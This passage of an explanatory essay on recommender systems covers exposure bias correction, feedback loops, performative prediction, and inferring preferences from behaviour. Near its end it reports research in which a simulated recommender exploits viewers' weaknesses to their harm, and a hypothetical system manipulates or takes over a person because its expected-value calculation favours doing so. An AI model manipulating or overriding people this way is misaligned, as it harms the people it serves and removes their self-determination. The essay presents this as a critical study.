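| Total | 2,000 | | 1,000 | 275 | 350 |

The raw click rate is 275 out of 1,000, or 27.5%. This is accurate for the viewers who were shown the video, but it overestimates how often people would click if everybody were shown it. The average over all 2,000 viewers is 17.5%.

The correction divides each click by the probability that the system showed the video to that viewer. One in ten non-cooks saw it, so their 5 clicks count as 50. Nine in ten cooks saw it, so their 270 clicks count as 300. The total is 350 out of 2,000 viewers, or 17.5%.

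Statisticians call the probability of being shown the propensity, and the method inverse propensity weighting. In general,

estimated click rate = (1/N) × the sum, over everyone who saw the video, of click / p,

where N is the number of viewers, "click" is 1 or 0, and p is that person's probability of seeing the video. It works because someone who would click contributes 1/p with probability p and nothing otherwise, which averages out to exactly 1. Someone who wouldn't click always contributes 0.

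Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016), in *Recommendations as Treatments*, applied this method to recommender systems by comparing them to medical trials. An operator wants to know how users would have responded to different recommendations, much as a doctor might want to know how patients would have fared under a different rule for prescribing a drug. In one test, they filled in the missing entries in a set of film ratings, then revealed about 5% of the complete set. High ratings were more likely to be revealed, as happens when people mostly watch films they expect to like. The researchers then scored several sets of predictions using only the revealed ratings.

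One set of predictions gave five stars to many films that people had rated one star. Another gave five stars to the same number of films that people had rated four stars, which is a much smaller error. Across all the ratings, the average error was 0.102 stars for the first set and 0.026 for the second. A plain average over the revealed ratings gave 0.011 and 0.173, which made the first set look better, because nearly all the one-star ratings it got wrong were missing. The weighted estimates matched the true errors to three decimal places.

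Schnabel and colleagues also trained models on real data. In a Yahoo music dataset, 15,400 people rated songs they picked themselves, and 5,400 of them also rated ten songs chosen at random. A weighted model trained on the self-picked songs predicted the random ones with an average squared error of 0.989, against 1.891 for the same kind of model without weights. On a smaller dataset, in which 290 people shopped for a coat in a simulated online store, weighting reduced the error from 1.202 to 1.093. In both datasets, ratings were missing mainly because of people's own choices, so neither experiment directly tests the correction on a feed's choices. A feed's operator should find its own choices easier to correct for, since it can look up the probabilities it used.

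### When the probability is zero, tiny or unrecorded

If the app never shows the video to non-cooks, p is zero for them and they contribute nothing to the sum. The estimate becomes 300 out of 2,000, or 15%, which is correct only if no non-cook would click. A common variant divides by the sum of the weights instead of by N and gives 30%, which is correct only if non-cooks would click at the same rate as cooks. We can't tell from the log which estimate is closer. The true rate could be anywhere from 15% to 65%, with the upper limit reached if every non-cook would click.

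This case is not unusual. A ranker that always plays the highest-scoring video gives it a probability of 1 and every other video a probability of 0, so the weights are all 1 and correct nothing.

Tiny probabilities cause a different problem. Suppose the app shows the video to just one non-cook, picked at random from the 1,000. This person has a 95% chance of not clicking, which gives an estimate of 15%. If they do click, their click counts as 1,000 and the estimate is 65%. The method is still right on average, at 17.5%, but both possible estimates are wrong.

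Operators can make the estimate vary less by capping the weights. With a cap of 100, the estimate is 15% without a click and 20% with one, and its average of 15.25% is slightly too low. Schnabel and colleagues reach the same conclusion from a bound on the error, which suggests that overstating small probabilities can help when it steadies the estimate more than it biases it.

If nobody recorded the probabilities, the operator has to estimate them from what it knows about viewers and videos. Rough estimates can still help. If the operator guesses that 20% of non-cooks saw the video when in fact 10% did, the corrected rate is 16.25%, much closer to 17.5% than the raw figure. Schnabel and colleagues deliberately made their estimated probabilities less and less accurate, and the weighted measures of accuracy never did worse than the unweighted ones.

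Their test did not include the more worrying possibility that exposure depended on something nobody recorded. Suppose the 100 non-cooks who saw the video were the ones who had searched for a cake recipe that week, and 15% of them clicked. The weighting divides their 15 clicks by 10%, which scales up an unrepresentative group, giving 150 clicks and an estimate of 22.5%. Chaney and colleagues advise operators at least to log information about the recommender alongside people's behaviour. This information is easy to record when the system makes its choice but may be impossible to reconstruct a year later.

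### What exploration costs

The remedy for zero or tiny probabilities of being shown is exploration, which means showing people some things so that the operator can learn from their responses, rather than because the model predicts they will like them. *Modeling Recommender Ecosystems* (Boutilier, Mladenov and Tennenholtz, 2023) argues that an effective recommender generally has to reduce its uncertainty actively, through exploration or by asking people about their preferences.

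Exploration gives viewers worse recommendations. Suppose that non-cooks click on cooking videos 5% of the time and on the app's best alternative 25% of the time. Each cooking video the app shows them instead of that alternative then loses 0.2 clicks on average. After a hundred such showings, the app has lost 20 clicks and can estimate the non-cooks' click rate on cooking videos to within about 2 percentage points (one standard error). Getting to within about 1 point takes four hundred showings and loses 80 clicks, so halving the uncertainty quadruples the lost clicks. The operator has to repeat this for every subject and every kind of viewer, and again when tastes change.

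Random exploration gives even less data about any one person. If the app reserves 5 of Ruth's 100 weekly videos for subjects chosen at random from 200, it will take 40 weeks to show her 200 exploratory videos. That is an average of one per subject, which is little evidence of her interest in any of them. Operators therefore pool data from similar viewers, which again raises the question of who counts as similar. Random videos can also be upsetting or unsuitable, so a sensible operator would exclude some of its videos from the selection.

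*Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) recommends exploring, or varying what people see, mainly where the system is unsure what they will engage with, since variety there improves learning and spreads exposure more fairly. Operators may also explore unintentionally. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026), which reports a field experiment, treats a "sleep reminder" as a form of forced exploration because people's responses to such interruptions also end up in the data for the next model.

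### What happens when operators retrain without correcting

Weighting corrects one batch of data, but operators retrain their models continually. Chaney and colleagues call this problem algorithmic confounding. The data mix what people like with what an earlier algorithm showed them, and a model trained on that data can't separate the two. The researchers measured the consequences in simulated communities of 100 users with fixed tastes.

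In each round, ten new items appeared and each user chose one item, influenced by their own tastes and the recommender's ranking. Chaney and colleagues compared six recommenders. Four were familiar kinds that ranked items by overall popularity, by the items' attributes, by what a user's friends had chosen, or by patterns in everybody's histories. The other two were a random recommender and an ideal one that ranked items by each user's true tastes. In some runs the models were trained once, and in others they were retrained every round for 90 rounds.

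The study measured how alike people's behaviour became by pairing each user with the user the recommender represented as most similar, then dividing the number of items both had chosen by the number either had chosen. (Two people who each watched ten videos, four of them the same, score 4/16, or 0.25.) When the recommenders were trained only once, the pairs became slightly more alike than under the ideal recommender, then became less alike again. With repeated retraining, all four familiar recommenders made the pairs more alike than the ideal one did, and the gap grew with each cycle, with no matching gain in how much users liked their choices. Users who liked their choices less had generally been homogenised more.

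*Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference* (2022) illustrates the mechanism with a toy film recommender. Because the recommender keeps choosing films based on ratings that its own earlier choices produced, it can wrongly infer that two users have the same tastes. Random recommendations avoid this error because they eventually include the films that would reveal the difference.

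The strength of the homogenising effect depends partly on how it is measured. *Simulation as Experiment* (2021) points out that Chaney and colleagues paired users according to the algorithm's model of them, which changes at each retraining. When it paired users by their true tastes instead, the results were very different, and not every recommender appeared to homogenise people more than the ideal one did. This is a serious objection to Chaney and colleagues' main result, but it has less force against their second measure, which paired users at random. On that measure, all four recommenders still made behaviour more uniform than the ideal one did. Both papers study simulated people, so neither shows how large the effect is on any real platform.

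Chaney and colleagues also tried weighting, and in a preliminary test it raised users' satisfaction and reduced the homogenisation. Their warning about testing is probably more immediately useful. Developers often judge a new model by how well it predicts past behaviour held back from training. If an older model shaped that behaviour, the test favours new models that resemble the old one. A model that would have shown Ruth more bicycle repair scores little better for it, because she had few chances to watch any.

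### When interests move as well

In those simulations people's tastes stay fixed and only their behaviour is distorted. In *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019) let interest respond to what the system shows. Each simulated user has a level of interest in each item, which sets the chance of a click. After every showing, interest moves a small step in one direction if the user clicked and in the other if they didn't. Jiang and colleagues call the process degenerate if interest can move arbitrarily far from where it began, towards obsession or aversion. They prove that, under fairly mild conditions, this happens for any item the system keeps showing indefinitely.

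They then ran five recommenders for 5,000 rounds, each choosing 5 of 100 items per round. One picked at random. One always picked the items in which the user's true interest was highest at that moment, and another picked those in which it would drift fastest. The other two, Thompson sampling and an upper-confidence-bound rule, are standard methods for balancing items that currently look best against trying others. Interests drifted fastest under the recommender that picked for drift, followed by the one using true interests, Thompson sampling, and the upper-confidence-bound rule. They drifted slowest by a wide margin under random picking.

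The recommender that used true interests is equivalent to one whose correction for exposure works perfectly. It moved people's interests much faster than random choice did, because it kept showing them whatever they already liked most. Adding a little random noise to this recommender sped up the drift, since noise sometimes uncovered items on which interests were more prone to run away. Only larger amounts slowed it. Combining constant random exploration with a steadily growing supply of new items worked best, because the system never had to show any item too often.

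All of this depends on how people respond to repetition. In the simplest version that Jiang and colleagues analyse, interest after each showing is (1 + k) times what it was before, plus a constant. If the constant is zero, interest starts at 1 and k is 0.1, interest reaches 6.7 after 20 showings and keeps growing. If k is −0.1, the person gets bored and interest falls to 0.12. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the real dynamics are usually unknown and that nobody observes interest directly. Their results are a warning about what accurate ranking would do to people whose interest grows with each showing, but they don't show how many such people there are.

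### Models that confirm themselves

Juan Carlos Perdomo and colleagues formalized the general problem mathematically in 2020 as performative prediction. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) surveys the work that followed. A prediction is performative if making it changes the outcome. If a site displays a video prominently because a model predicts that a visitor will like it, the visitor is more likely to watch it. A prediction can also make itself less accurate, as when a forecast that a road will be quiet leads drivers to crowd onto it.

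Ordinary machine learning assumes a fixed source of data. Perdomo and colleagues replace it with a rule D that gives, for each model θ, the data that would result from using that model. A model θ_S is performatively stable if it fits the data it produces at least as well as any other model fits those same data, meaning that it minimises Risk(θ, D(θ_S)). A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest error when each model is tested on the data it would itself produce, meaning that it minimises Risk(θ, D(θ)).

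Suppose the app predicts the chance q that Ruth will watch a pottery video, and displays the video more prominently the higher q is. She would watch 20% of the time with no prominence at all, and the display adds half of q, so her actual chance is 0.2 + 0.5q. The operator starts at q = 0.8, and she watches 60% of the time. After retraining, the app predicts 0.6, so she watches 50% of the time. The next predictions are 0.5, 0.45 and 0.425, and they settle at 0.4, where she watches as often as the app predicts. Predictions that start at zero also settle at 0.4.

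The prediction of 0.4 is stable, but it isn't the best by the operator's own measure, average squared error. If Ruth watches with probability p and the prediction is q, that error is p(1 − p) + (p − q)². At q = 0.4, p is also 0.4 and the error is 0.24. At q = 0, she watches 20% of the time and the error is 0.20. The operator won't discover this by retraining, because every night's data match the prediction of 0.4. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call echo chambers an apt metaphor for stable points like this one. The operator can check that a model is stable using only the data at hand, but showing that it is optimal requires knowing what people would do under models the operator has never used.

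Predicting zero is best only in the sense that it gives the smallest error, because burying the pottery video makes Ruth easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish learning, in which a model gets better at fitting people as they are, from steering, in which it reduces its error by moving people to where they are easier to fit. An operator who wanted Ruth to watch more, rather than to predict her accurately, would steer the other way, setting q to 1 so that she watched 70% of the time. None of these figures matches the 20% of the time she would watch without a push.

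Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges on a single stable model if the data respond weakly enough to the model and the error measure meets certain smoothness and curvature conditions. In the pottery example the response is one half, so each round halves the distance to 0.4. When the response is abrupt, retraining may never settle. Suppose that Ruth watches 70% of comedy clips when they are occasional and 30% when they are constant, and that the app fills her feed with them whenever it predicts 50% or more. The prediction will alternate between 70% and 30% indefinitely. If she instead watched 60% when they were constant and 30% when they were occasional, both predictions would be stable, and the app's first prediction would determine which one it settled on.

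Much of the work from 2026 concerns when retraining can be trusted to converge on a stable model. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) cites a proof that finding a stable model is PPAD-hard once feedback is strong, meaning that no efficient method is known and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. By contrast, *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) proves that suitably adjusted retraining can converge despite strong feedback if the data contain even a small signal that the model doesn't influence.

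The same paper shows that, when outcomes depend linearly on predictions, two successive updates are enough to identify the strength of the feedback. In the pottery example, the predictions went from 0.8 to 0.6 to 0.5. The second change was half the first, so the strength of the feedback is 0.5. Subtracting 0.5 × 0.8 from 0.6 leaves 0.2, which is how often Ruth would watch unprompted. An operator could in principle recover this rate from an ordinary history of retraining, though no single night's log contains it. However, the calculation depends heavily on the relationship being linear, and real viewers also change for reasons unrelated to the app.

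A further complication with recommenders is that people respond to everything a system has shown them, not just to its latest model. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) accounts for this by defining stability for a sequence of models. A sequence is stable if no single fixed model would have done better on the data that the whole sequence produced. The paper shows that a well-known family of learning algorithms produces such sequences however the data respond to the models. The result is impressively general, but the standard is modest, because a sequence could meet it while steering people in any direction.

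Perdomo and colleagues' guarantee also assumes that the operator sees everyone's outcomes. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) drop that assumption in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, and find that retraining only on the observed outcomes can misdirect the process and break the guarantee of convergence. They instead train against the worst case within a plausible range for the missing outcomes, which keeps the model within a bounded distance of the true stable point. For the non-cooks who never saw the cooking video, that range might be a click rate between 2% and 10%. The range has to come from a source other than the log.

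### What a corrected log still measures

If an operator randomises some of its choices of video and records the probabilities, it can weight its data to estimate what people would have done with a different selection. The estimate still describes their behaviour on the same screen, with the same buttons and defaults. Even if the app chose every clip at random, automatic play would still add to Ruth's viewing time, and weighting by the clips' probabilities would not remove the extra minutes. To learn the effect of having automatic play on by default, the operator would have to randomise that default.

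Weighting also measures people's interests as they are when the data is recorded, including any changes caused by what they were shown. If six months of comedy have reduced Ruth's interest in bicycles, a perfectly fair sample of her reactions will correctly show that she now skips the repair lessons.

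## Choosing a model of how wants become choices

Suppose an operator has corrected its log and can estimate how often Ruth would pick each video from any selection. To infer what she wants from those frequencies, it still needs a model of how a person's wants turn into choices, including mistaken ones. Two models can lead to opposite conclusions from the same frequencies.

### The usual formula

The common starting point is the noisy rule that developers use for reward models and much of inverse reinforcement learning. Its general form covers any number of options and has an extra parameter, β:

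probability of choosing A = e^(β × r(A)) / the sum of e^(β × r(option)) over all the available options.

Researchers call a person who follows this rule Boltzmann-rational. β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. If A is worth 1 unit more than B, the person picks A 50% of the time when β is 0, 62% when it is 0.5, 73% when it is 1 and 95% when it is 3. As β grows without limit, the chance that the person picks the best option approaches 100%.

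Choices reveal only β multiplied by the difference in reward. If someone picks A over B 73% of the time, A is worth 1 unit more than B if β is 1, but half a unit more if β is 2. Since the ranking is the same either way, modellers often set β to 1.

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) gives a justification for the formula. If we know only how far a person's choices fall short of the best available on average, the formula gives the pattern of choice that fits this fact with the greatest entropy, and so with the fewest further assumptions. That is a good reason to use it when we know nothing else about a person's mistakes. But the formula treats mistakes as random slips that are rarer when more is at stake, and people also err consistently in one direction.

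### Treating other behaviour as choice

Jeon and colleagues apply the same formula to behaviour that doesn't look like choosing, an idea they call reward-rational choice. The modeller has to specify the options a person had and the outcomes each option corresponds to, since only outcomes have rewards. The paper's examples come from robotics.

| What the person does | Options they are assumed to have had | What each option stands for |
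|---|---|---|
| Picks one of two robot movements | The two movements | The movements themselves |
| Switches a robot off | Switching it off, or doing nothing | The robot stopping where it is, or carrying on |
| Says "Do not go into the water" | The other instructions they could have given | Any route that fits the instruction |
| Punishes a robot | Rewarding it, or punishing it | What it did, or what the person had expected it to do |

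The third row shows why the options matter. A robot that never moves obeys the instruction about the water, but a person who wanted it to stay still would have said so. A modeller who considers the instructions the person didn't give can therefore rule out that reading.

Once the modeller has specified the options, each act changes the probabilities of the rival reward functions. Suppose the operator thinks it equally likely that Ruth values comedy 1 unit above repair or 1 unit below it. With β at 1, one choice of comedy raises the probability that she values comedy more from 50% to 73%, and three in a row raise it to 95%. Closing the app can be treated as switching off the robot, where the alternative is letting the feed continue. The kind of feedback a person gives may also be informative, because someone who closes the app when they could have swiped has presumably seen something worse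 than a dull clip.

Jeon and colleagues warn that a modeller who has to guess which options a person had may guess wrong. If the operator assumes that Ruth could have watched choral singing whenever she watched comedy, it will conclude that she strongly prefers comedy, even if the app never offered her any singing. Jeon and colleagues also warn that a robot with the wrong model of a person may infer a worse reward function than a designer could have written by hand.

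### A pull from automatic play

Suppose Ruth picks a junk clip over a documentary 73% of the time. With β at 1, the formula implies that the clip is worth 1 unit more to her.

In this app, however, the clip starts by itself, while she has to tap to get the documentary. Suppose automatic play adds a pull of 2 towards the clip, which affects her choice without making the clip any better. Her choices now reflect the clip's reward plus 2, so

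r(clip) + 2 − r(documentary) = 1,

and r(clip) − r(documentary) is −1. The documentary is worth 1 unit more to her, although nothing in the data has changed.

| Model | Clip's worth minus documentary's | Picks clip with automatic play | Picks clip without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pull | +1 | 73% | 73% |
| Pull of 2 | −1 | 73% | 27% |

A log collected entirely with automatic play on can't distinguish the models. If the operator randomises the default and Ruth picks the clip 27% of the time without automatic play, the resulting data can be used to reject the first model.

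We still don't know what she wants. Perhaps Ruth dislikes tapping, and being spared it is worth 2 units to her. If so, automatic play doesn't mislead her, since it provides something she values. This third model also predicts 73% with automatic play and 27% without it. But the two remaining models differ on whether Ruth is better off with a clip that starts by itself or a documentary she has to tap for. Further experiments with the default can't separate them, because they predict the same choices and differ only in whether they treat the default's effect as a mistake or a preference.

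### Why behaviour alone can't separate wants from mistakes

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that this problem is general. They describe a person by a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, which is the process, with its errors and biases, by which the person turns wants into actions. An observer must infer both from the person's policy, meaning what the person does in each situation. They generously assume that the observer knows the whole policy, including what the person would do in situations that have never come up.

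Their first result is that every reward function fits every policy. Any reward function can be paired with a planner that ignores rewards and always produces the observed policy. This pair explains everything the person does, so behaviour alone can't rule out any account of what they want.

Researchers already knew of milder ambiguities. Adding a constant to every reward or doubling every reward changes no choices, but this is harmless because the person's ranking stays the same. Other ambiguities disappear if the observer can watch a perfectly rational person in enough different environments. Watching longer doesn't help here, since the observer already knows the complete policy. A wrong guess can also lead to a large shortfall. Whatever an AI system does on the person's behalf, some reward function that fits the evidence makes its shortfall at least half the worst possible.

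Armstrong and Mindermann's main argument is that a preference for simple explanations, known as Occam's razor, doesn't rule out these explanations, even though most of them seem absurd. Suppose again that Ruth picks repair lessons in the afternoon and comedy late at night. The first row below gives a sensible explanation, and the other three give the ones that Armstrong and Mindermann call degenerate.

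| What Ruth wants | How she turns wants into choices |
|---|---|
| Repair lessons more than comedy | Picks what she wants when rested, and what is easiest when tired |
| Nothing: every outcome is worth 0 | Picks repair in the afternoon and comedy at night, whatever she wants |
| Exactly what she does: 1 for each choice she makes, 0 for any other | Always picks the highest immediate reward |
| The opposite of what she does: −1 for each choice she makes, 0 for any other | Always picks the lowest immediate reward |

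They measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Running the planner on the reward function in any explanation that fits Ruth produces her policy, and a few more instructions turn that policy into each degenerate explanation. Suppose the simplest explanation of any kind takes 10,000 characters of code, running its planner takes another 50, and converting the result into a degenerate explanation takes 50 more. Then each of the three degenerate explanations takes at most 10,100 characters, so all three are among the simplest explanations available.

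The sensible explanation is probably longer. It has to specify how much tiredness affects Ruth, at what hours and for which kinds of video, and her policy doesn't determine how much of her viewing is due to tiredness and how much to a taste for comedy. Armstrong and Mindermann mention an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account of a person would have to include the strength of that effect for each product. People in different cultures also disagree about what counts as irrational, and individuals change their minds about it. This part of Armstrong and Mindermann's case is a conjecture that they support with examples but don't prove.

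Another part doesn't depend on the conjecture. We can reverse both halves of the sensible explanation, so that Ruth prefers comedy to repair and her planner does whatever the original planner would do for someone with the opposite wants. The two reversals cancel out, so the behaviour is identical, and the program is barely longer. Even if a search for simplicity found the sensible explanation, it would therefore give us almost no reason to prefer it to the reversed one.

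All of this depends on the programming language, since a program may be short in one language and long in another. Someone could design a language in which the sensible explanation is a single character and every other explanation is very long. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict their claim to "reasonable" languages, in which simple operations such as running a planner on a reward function or reversing a sign take little code. They acknowledge that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable. This is a gap in the argument, but an operator probably couldn't use it, because designing a language that favours the right explanation of Ruth would require already knowing which explanation was right. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't remove the problem either.

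### How accurate the model has to be

An operator has to assume something about how Ruth chooses, so it helps to know how wrong that assumption can be before the conclusions are wrong too. Skalse and Abate (2022) worked this out for the standard models in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The strictest model, in which people always choose the best option, gives no guarantee of correct conclusions if it is wrong in any way.

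The noisy formula does better. Even if Ruth doesn't follow it, an operator who uses it will correctly identify what is best for her, as long as she takes her best option more often than any other in every situation. The automatic play example doesn't meet this condition. Ruth picks the documentary, her best option, only 27% of the time, so the operator wrongly concludes that the clip is better. Designers can also use this condition, which comes from Skalse and Abate, to check whether an interface ever makes a worse option the most likely choice.

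An operator often needs to know how much better one option is than another, so that it can decide whether one improvement is worth giving up another. It can rank all possible courses of action correctly only if it makes no error other than using the wrong β, and the true β is the same in every situation. Suppose Ruth's β is 2 in the morning, when she is alert, and 0.5 at night. In the morning she chooses between two videos whose worth to her differs by 0.5, and picks the better one 73% of the time. At night she chooses between two that differ by 1.5, and picks the better one 68% of the time. An operator that assumes β is always 1 will estimate the differences as 1 and 0.75. It identifies the better video both times, but wrongly concludes that the morning choice matters more to her.

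In that first paper, Skalse and Abate classed an inferred reward function as either equivalent to the true one or not. They guessed that small errors in some other assumptions would produce similar rankings of courses of action, but left this for later work. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) measured how far apart two reward functions are on a scale from 0, where they rank every course of action identically, to 1, and found that the rankings were less similar than they had guessed.

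One of the assumptions is the discount rate, or how much less a reward counts the longer a person has to wait for it. Suppose Ruth is indifferent between an evening of comedy, worth 1, and a repair lesson that pays off when she rides her bicycle 100 days later. The ride must be worth 2.7 to her if she discounts by 1% a day, and 7.5 if she discounts by 2%. Assuming 2% when the true rate is 1% therefore nearly triples the inferred value of the ride. Skalse and Abate prove that, under the standard models, any error in the discount rate, however small, makes it impossible to guarantee a distance below 0.5, which they describe as very large. Published estimates of how people discount the future vary widely, so an operator is unlikely to get the rate exactly right.

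They prove the same for errors about what each action leads to, such as the chance that the next clip after a swipe is a good one. They also show that two people can behave almost identically while their reward functions are as far apart as the scale allows. This can happen, for example, when both people are nearly indifferent. If Ruth picks A over B 50.1% of the time, the formula gives her a slight preference for A, and at 49.9% it gives her a slight preference for B. The distance measure ignores how strong a preference is, so it counts these as opposites.

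These are worst-case results. A guarantee must hold for every possible reward function, so a single bad case breaks it, and the theorems don't establish how often such cases arise in practice. Narrowing the range of reward functions can help. For instance, if only one event has any value, the discount rate no longer affects which course of action is best. But this adds the assumption that the person's real wants lie within the narrower range. Skalse and Abate conclude that developers should use inferred rewards cautiously and examine them before relying on them.

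### Better models of people's mistakes

One simple improvement is to keep the noisy formula and estimate β, an approach that *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) tests on simulated people with biases. This should help when people are more or less careless than the modeller assumed. It can't correct for a pull like automatic play, because if Ruth picks the clip 73% of the time, every positive value of β implies that she prefers it.

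**Modelling known biases.** A modeller who knows how people go wrong can build those errors into the planner. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. Under the noisy formula, it is unclear whether she underestimated the work or wanted to finish even later. Psychologists know that people tend to underestimate how long tasks take, and when the model includes this tendency, the natural conclusion is that she underestimated the work.

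Assuming the wrong bias can be worse than assuming none. If the modeller instead assumes that the student overvalues immediate rewards, it may infer that she enjoys writing through the night. Shah and colleagues imagine a system that then deletes her draft so that she can enjoy writing it again. Bias models also need the right kind of data. *Learning Objective Functions from Many Diverse Signals* (Milli, 2022) shows that a modeller who ignores temptation can't recover what a person wanted before being tempted. Milli also found that assuming people simply act on their rewards led to more robust results than the more elaborate assumption that they are trying to teach the system what they want.

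When a modeller does know a person's bias, it can even help reveal what the person wants. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational person would move away from a hole whichever of two rewards they preferred, so their movement reveals nothing about their preference. An over-optimistic person takes the risk and heads for the reward they like more, so an observer who knows about the optimism can tell which reward they prefer.

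**Learning biases from tasks with known goals.** If the observer knows what a person is trying to do, any failure to do it must come from the planner. Suppose Ruth tells the app she wants to fix a puncture, but on four evenings out of ten she ends up watching comedy. The operator could use this to estimate how easily the feed distracts her, then allow for that when it doesn't know her goal.

Shah and colleagues tried this with simulated people moving around small grids in which some squares had rewards. Some of these people were rational, while others were short-sighted, discounted the future inconsistently, or misjudged risks. Each type also had a noisy version. The researchers trained a neural network to imitate how these people planned and used it to infer the rewards. They then measured how much of the available reward a perfect planner would collect by pursuing the inferred rewards.

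| Method | Share of the available reward, average over all types |
|---|---|
| Learned the planner from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Started from a near-rational planner, then learned planner and rewards together | 86.4% |
| Assumed noisy rationality | 79.7% |
| Assumed perfect rationality | 67.0% |
| Learned planner and rewards together with no near-rational start | 2.6% |

Learning the simulated person's bias worked better than assuming the wrong one, but the neural network planned imprecisely. When the simulated person was perfectly rational, an exact planner recovered 98.1% of the reward, compared with 86.9% for the network that had learned from known rewards. Shah and colleagues concluded that this loss of precision outweighed the benefit of learning the bias.

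The last row is a small demonstration of Armstrong and Mindermann's result. With nothing tying the planner to rationality, the method recovered almost none of the reward but was the best at predicting behaviour. In new grids with the walls moved, it correctly predicted 72.4% of the rational person's actions, compared with 63.6% for the version with a near-rational start. An operator that judged the two by their predictions would have chosen the one that had learned almost nothing about what the person wanted.

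Simulated people in a grid are very different from Ruth. The method also assumes that people make the same mistakes in different tasks, which Shah and colleagues call a strong assumption. Ruth may resist distractions better when she has a flat tyre than when she is bored.

**Assuming something about what people want.** Armstrong and Mindermann don't think their result is a reason for despair. People constantly judge what others want and when they are being foolish, and they often agree. The theorem applies to people as well as machines, so people must share assumptions they did not get from observing behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, beliefs about which wants are likely and what counts as roughly rational. In *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (2022), Gorman and Armstrong give the example that someone who is red in the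 face and shouting insults is probably angry, and that this is not a good thing. They consider a complete list of such assumptions too complex to write by hand.

An operator needs only a few such assumptions to interpret Ruth's choices between the clip and the documentary. It might assume, for example, that if a pull disappears when a default is removed, that pull isn't part of what the viewer wants. The operator would then choose the model in which the documentary is worth more to her. Someone who thinks people value convenience could reasonably object, and the operator couldn't answer that objection with more viewing data.

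Evidence about how the chooser works internally might help too. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker hand in which Alice would make the same bet whether she wanted to win money or to flatter her opponent by losing. If Alice were a computer program, someone could read the code and see whether it estimated the strength of her cards or her opponent's confidence. They would need to know what the parts of the program represent, and this is far harder to work out for a human brain.

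### Exploiting the mistakes

An operator that estimates how strongly automatic play influences Ruth can use the estimate both to find out what she wants and to decide which clip to start automatically. Gorman and Armstrong argue that the second use makes it more dangerous for an AI system to learn people's irrationalities than their preferences.

They illustrate the danger with a simulated recommender that picks one video a day from 1,000 and is designed to get the viewer to finish it. Each video has five features related to what people enjoy, such as genre, and five related to tricks, such as cliffhangers. Each viewer has five matching numbers for their tastes and five for their weaknesses to tricks. D is the squared distance between the video's first five features and the viewer's tastes, and T is the squared distance between its tricks and the viewer's weaknesses. The chance that the viewer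 finishes the video is e^(−D − T). The benefit to the viewer is 10 − 100D, where 0 is the benefit of whatever they would otherwise be doing.

For example, suppose one video has D = 0.05 and T = 0.7, and another has D = 0.15 and T = 0.1. Viewers finish the first video 47% of the time and gain 5 from it. They finish the second video 78% of the time and lose 5. A system that maximises completed videos will choose the second.

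In a simulation of 150 viewers, a recommender with full information about tastes and weaknesses got viewers to finish about 77% of its videos but left them worse off, with a benefit of about −2.4. One that always chose the video closest to the viewer's tastes got them to finish 46%, with a benefit of about +3. A recommender that began with only the viewer's tastes did less harm at first than the others that maximised completion, but did more harm as it worked out the viewer's weaknesses from what they finished.

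Some of this follows from how Gorman and Armstrong set up the simulation. They decided in advance which features were tricks, gave the tricks no value, and chose the numbers in the formula for benefit, so the −2.4 is not an estimate for any real app. The simulation does show that knowing a person better doesn't help them if the training target stays the same. Gorman and Armstrong recommend that AI systems learn values directly instead of learning biases and then deducing values from behaviour. That is sensible where it's possible, but an operator with only a behaviour log can't do it, because interpreting the log requires some account of people's mistakes.

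Changing the target to the person's own reward function doesn't remove the danger entirely. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann consider a system that can override a person's behaviour, for instance through manipulative advertising, and is slightly unsure what the person really wants. Suppose leaving Ruth alone is worth 10 by her present tastes. The system could instead give her a craving that is very easy to satisfy. Doing so is worth 1,000 if the craving counts as what she really wants, and 2 by her present tastes. If the system gives the craving a 1% chance of counting, overriding her has an expected value of 0.01 × 1,000 + 0.99 × 2, or about 12, so the system does it.

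Even a system that was certain of Ruth's tastes could gain by taking over, because it could pursue them better than she does. Armstrong and Mindermann note that their mathematics does not yet account for mental integrity or self-determination.

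## Telling wanted use from compulsive use

Ruth might watch comedy for an hour because she enjoys it, or because the next clip always starts before she gets round to stopping. Her watch time is the same in both cases. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, show that this ambiguity can mislead even an operator that only wants what is good for its users. They compare the operator to a party host who refills a bowl of crisps because a guest has emptied it, when the guest may love crisps or may be hoping that somebody will take the bowl away.

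### Two selves in one session

Kleinberg and colleagues model a person as an impulsive self (system 1) and a reflective self (system 2). The reflective self decides whether to open the app, knowing roughly what a visit will be like. The person then watches items one at a time, and four numbers determine how the session goes.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| v | Average worth of an item to the reflective self, while it still wants to watch |
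| W | Worth of whatever the person would otherwise do in the time an item takes |
| q | Chance, after each item, that the reflective self still wants more |
| p | Chance that an item appeals to the impulsive self, so that the person goes straight on to the next |

They call q the "span" of the content and p its "moreishness", the quality that makes people take one more crisp.

A session has two phases. In the first, Ruth still wants to watch. This phase lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average, and each item is worth v − W more to her than what she would otherwise be doing. In the second, she has had enough but keeps watching for as long as each item pulls her on to the next. She watches p/(1 − p) of these extra items on average, gets nothing from them, and loses W on each. Adding the two phases gives

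expected worth of a session = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

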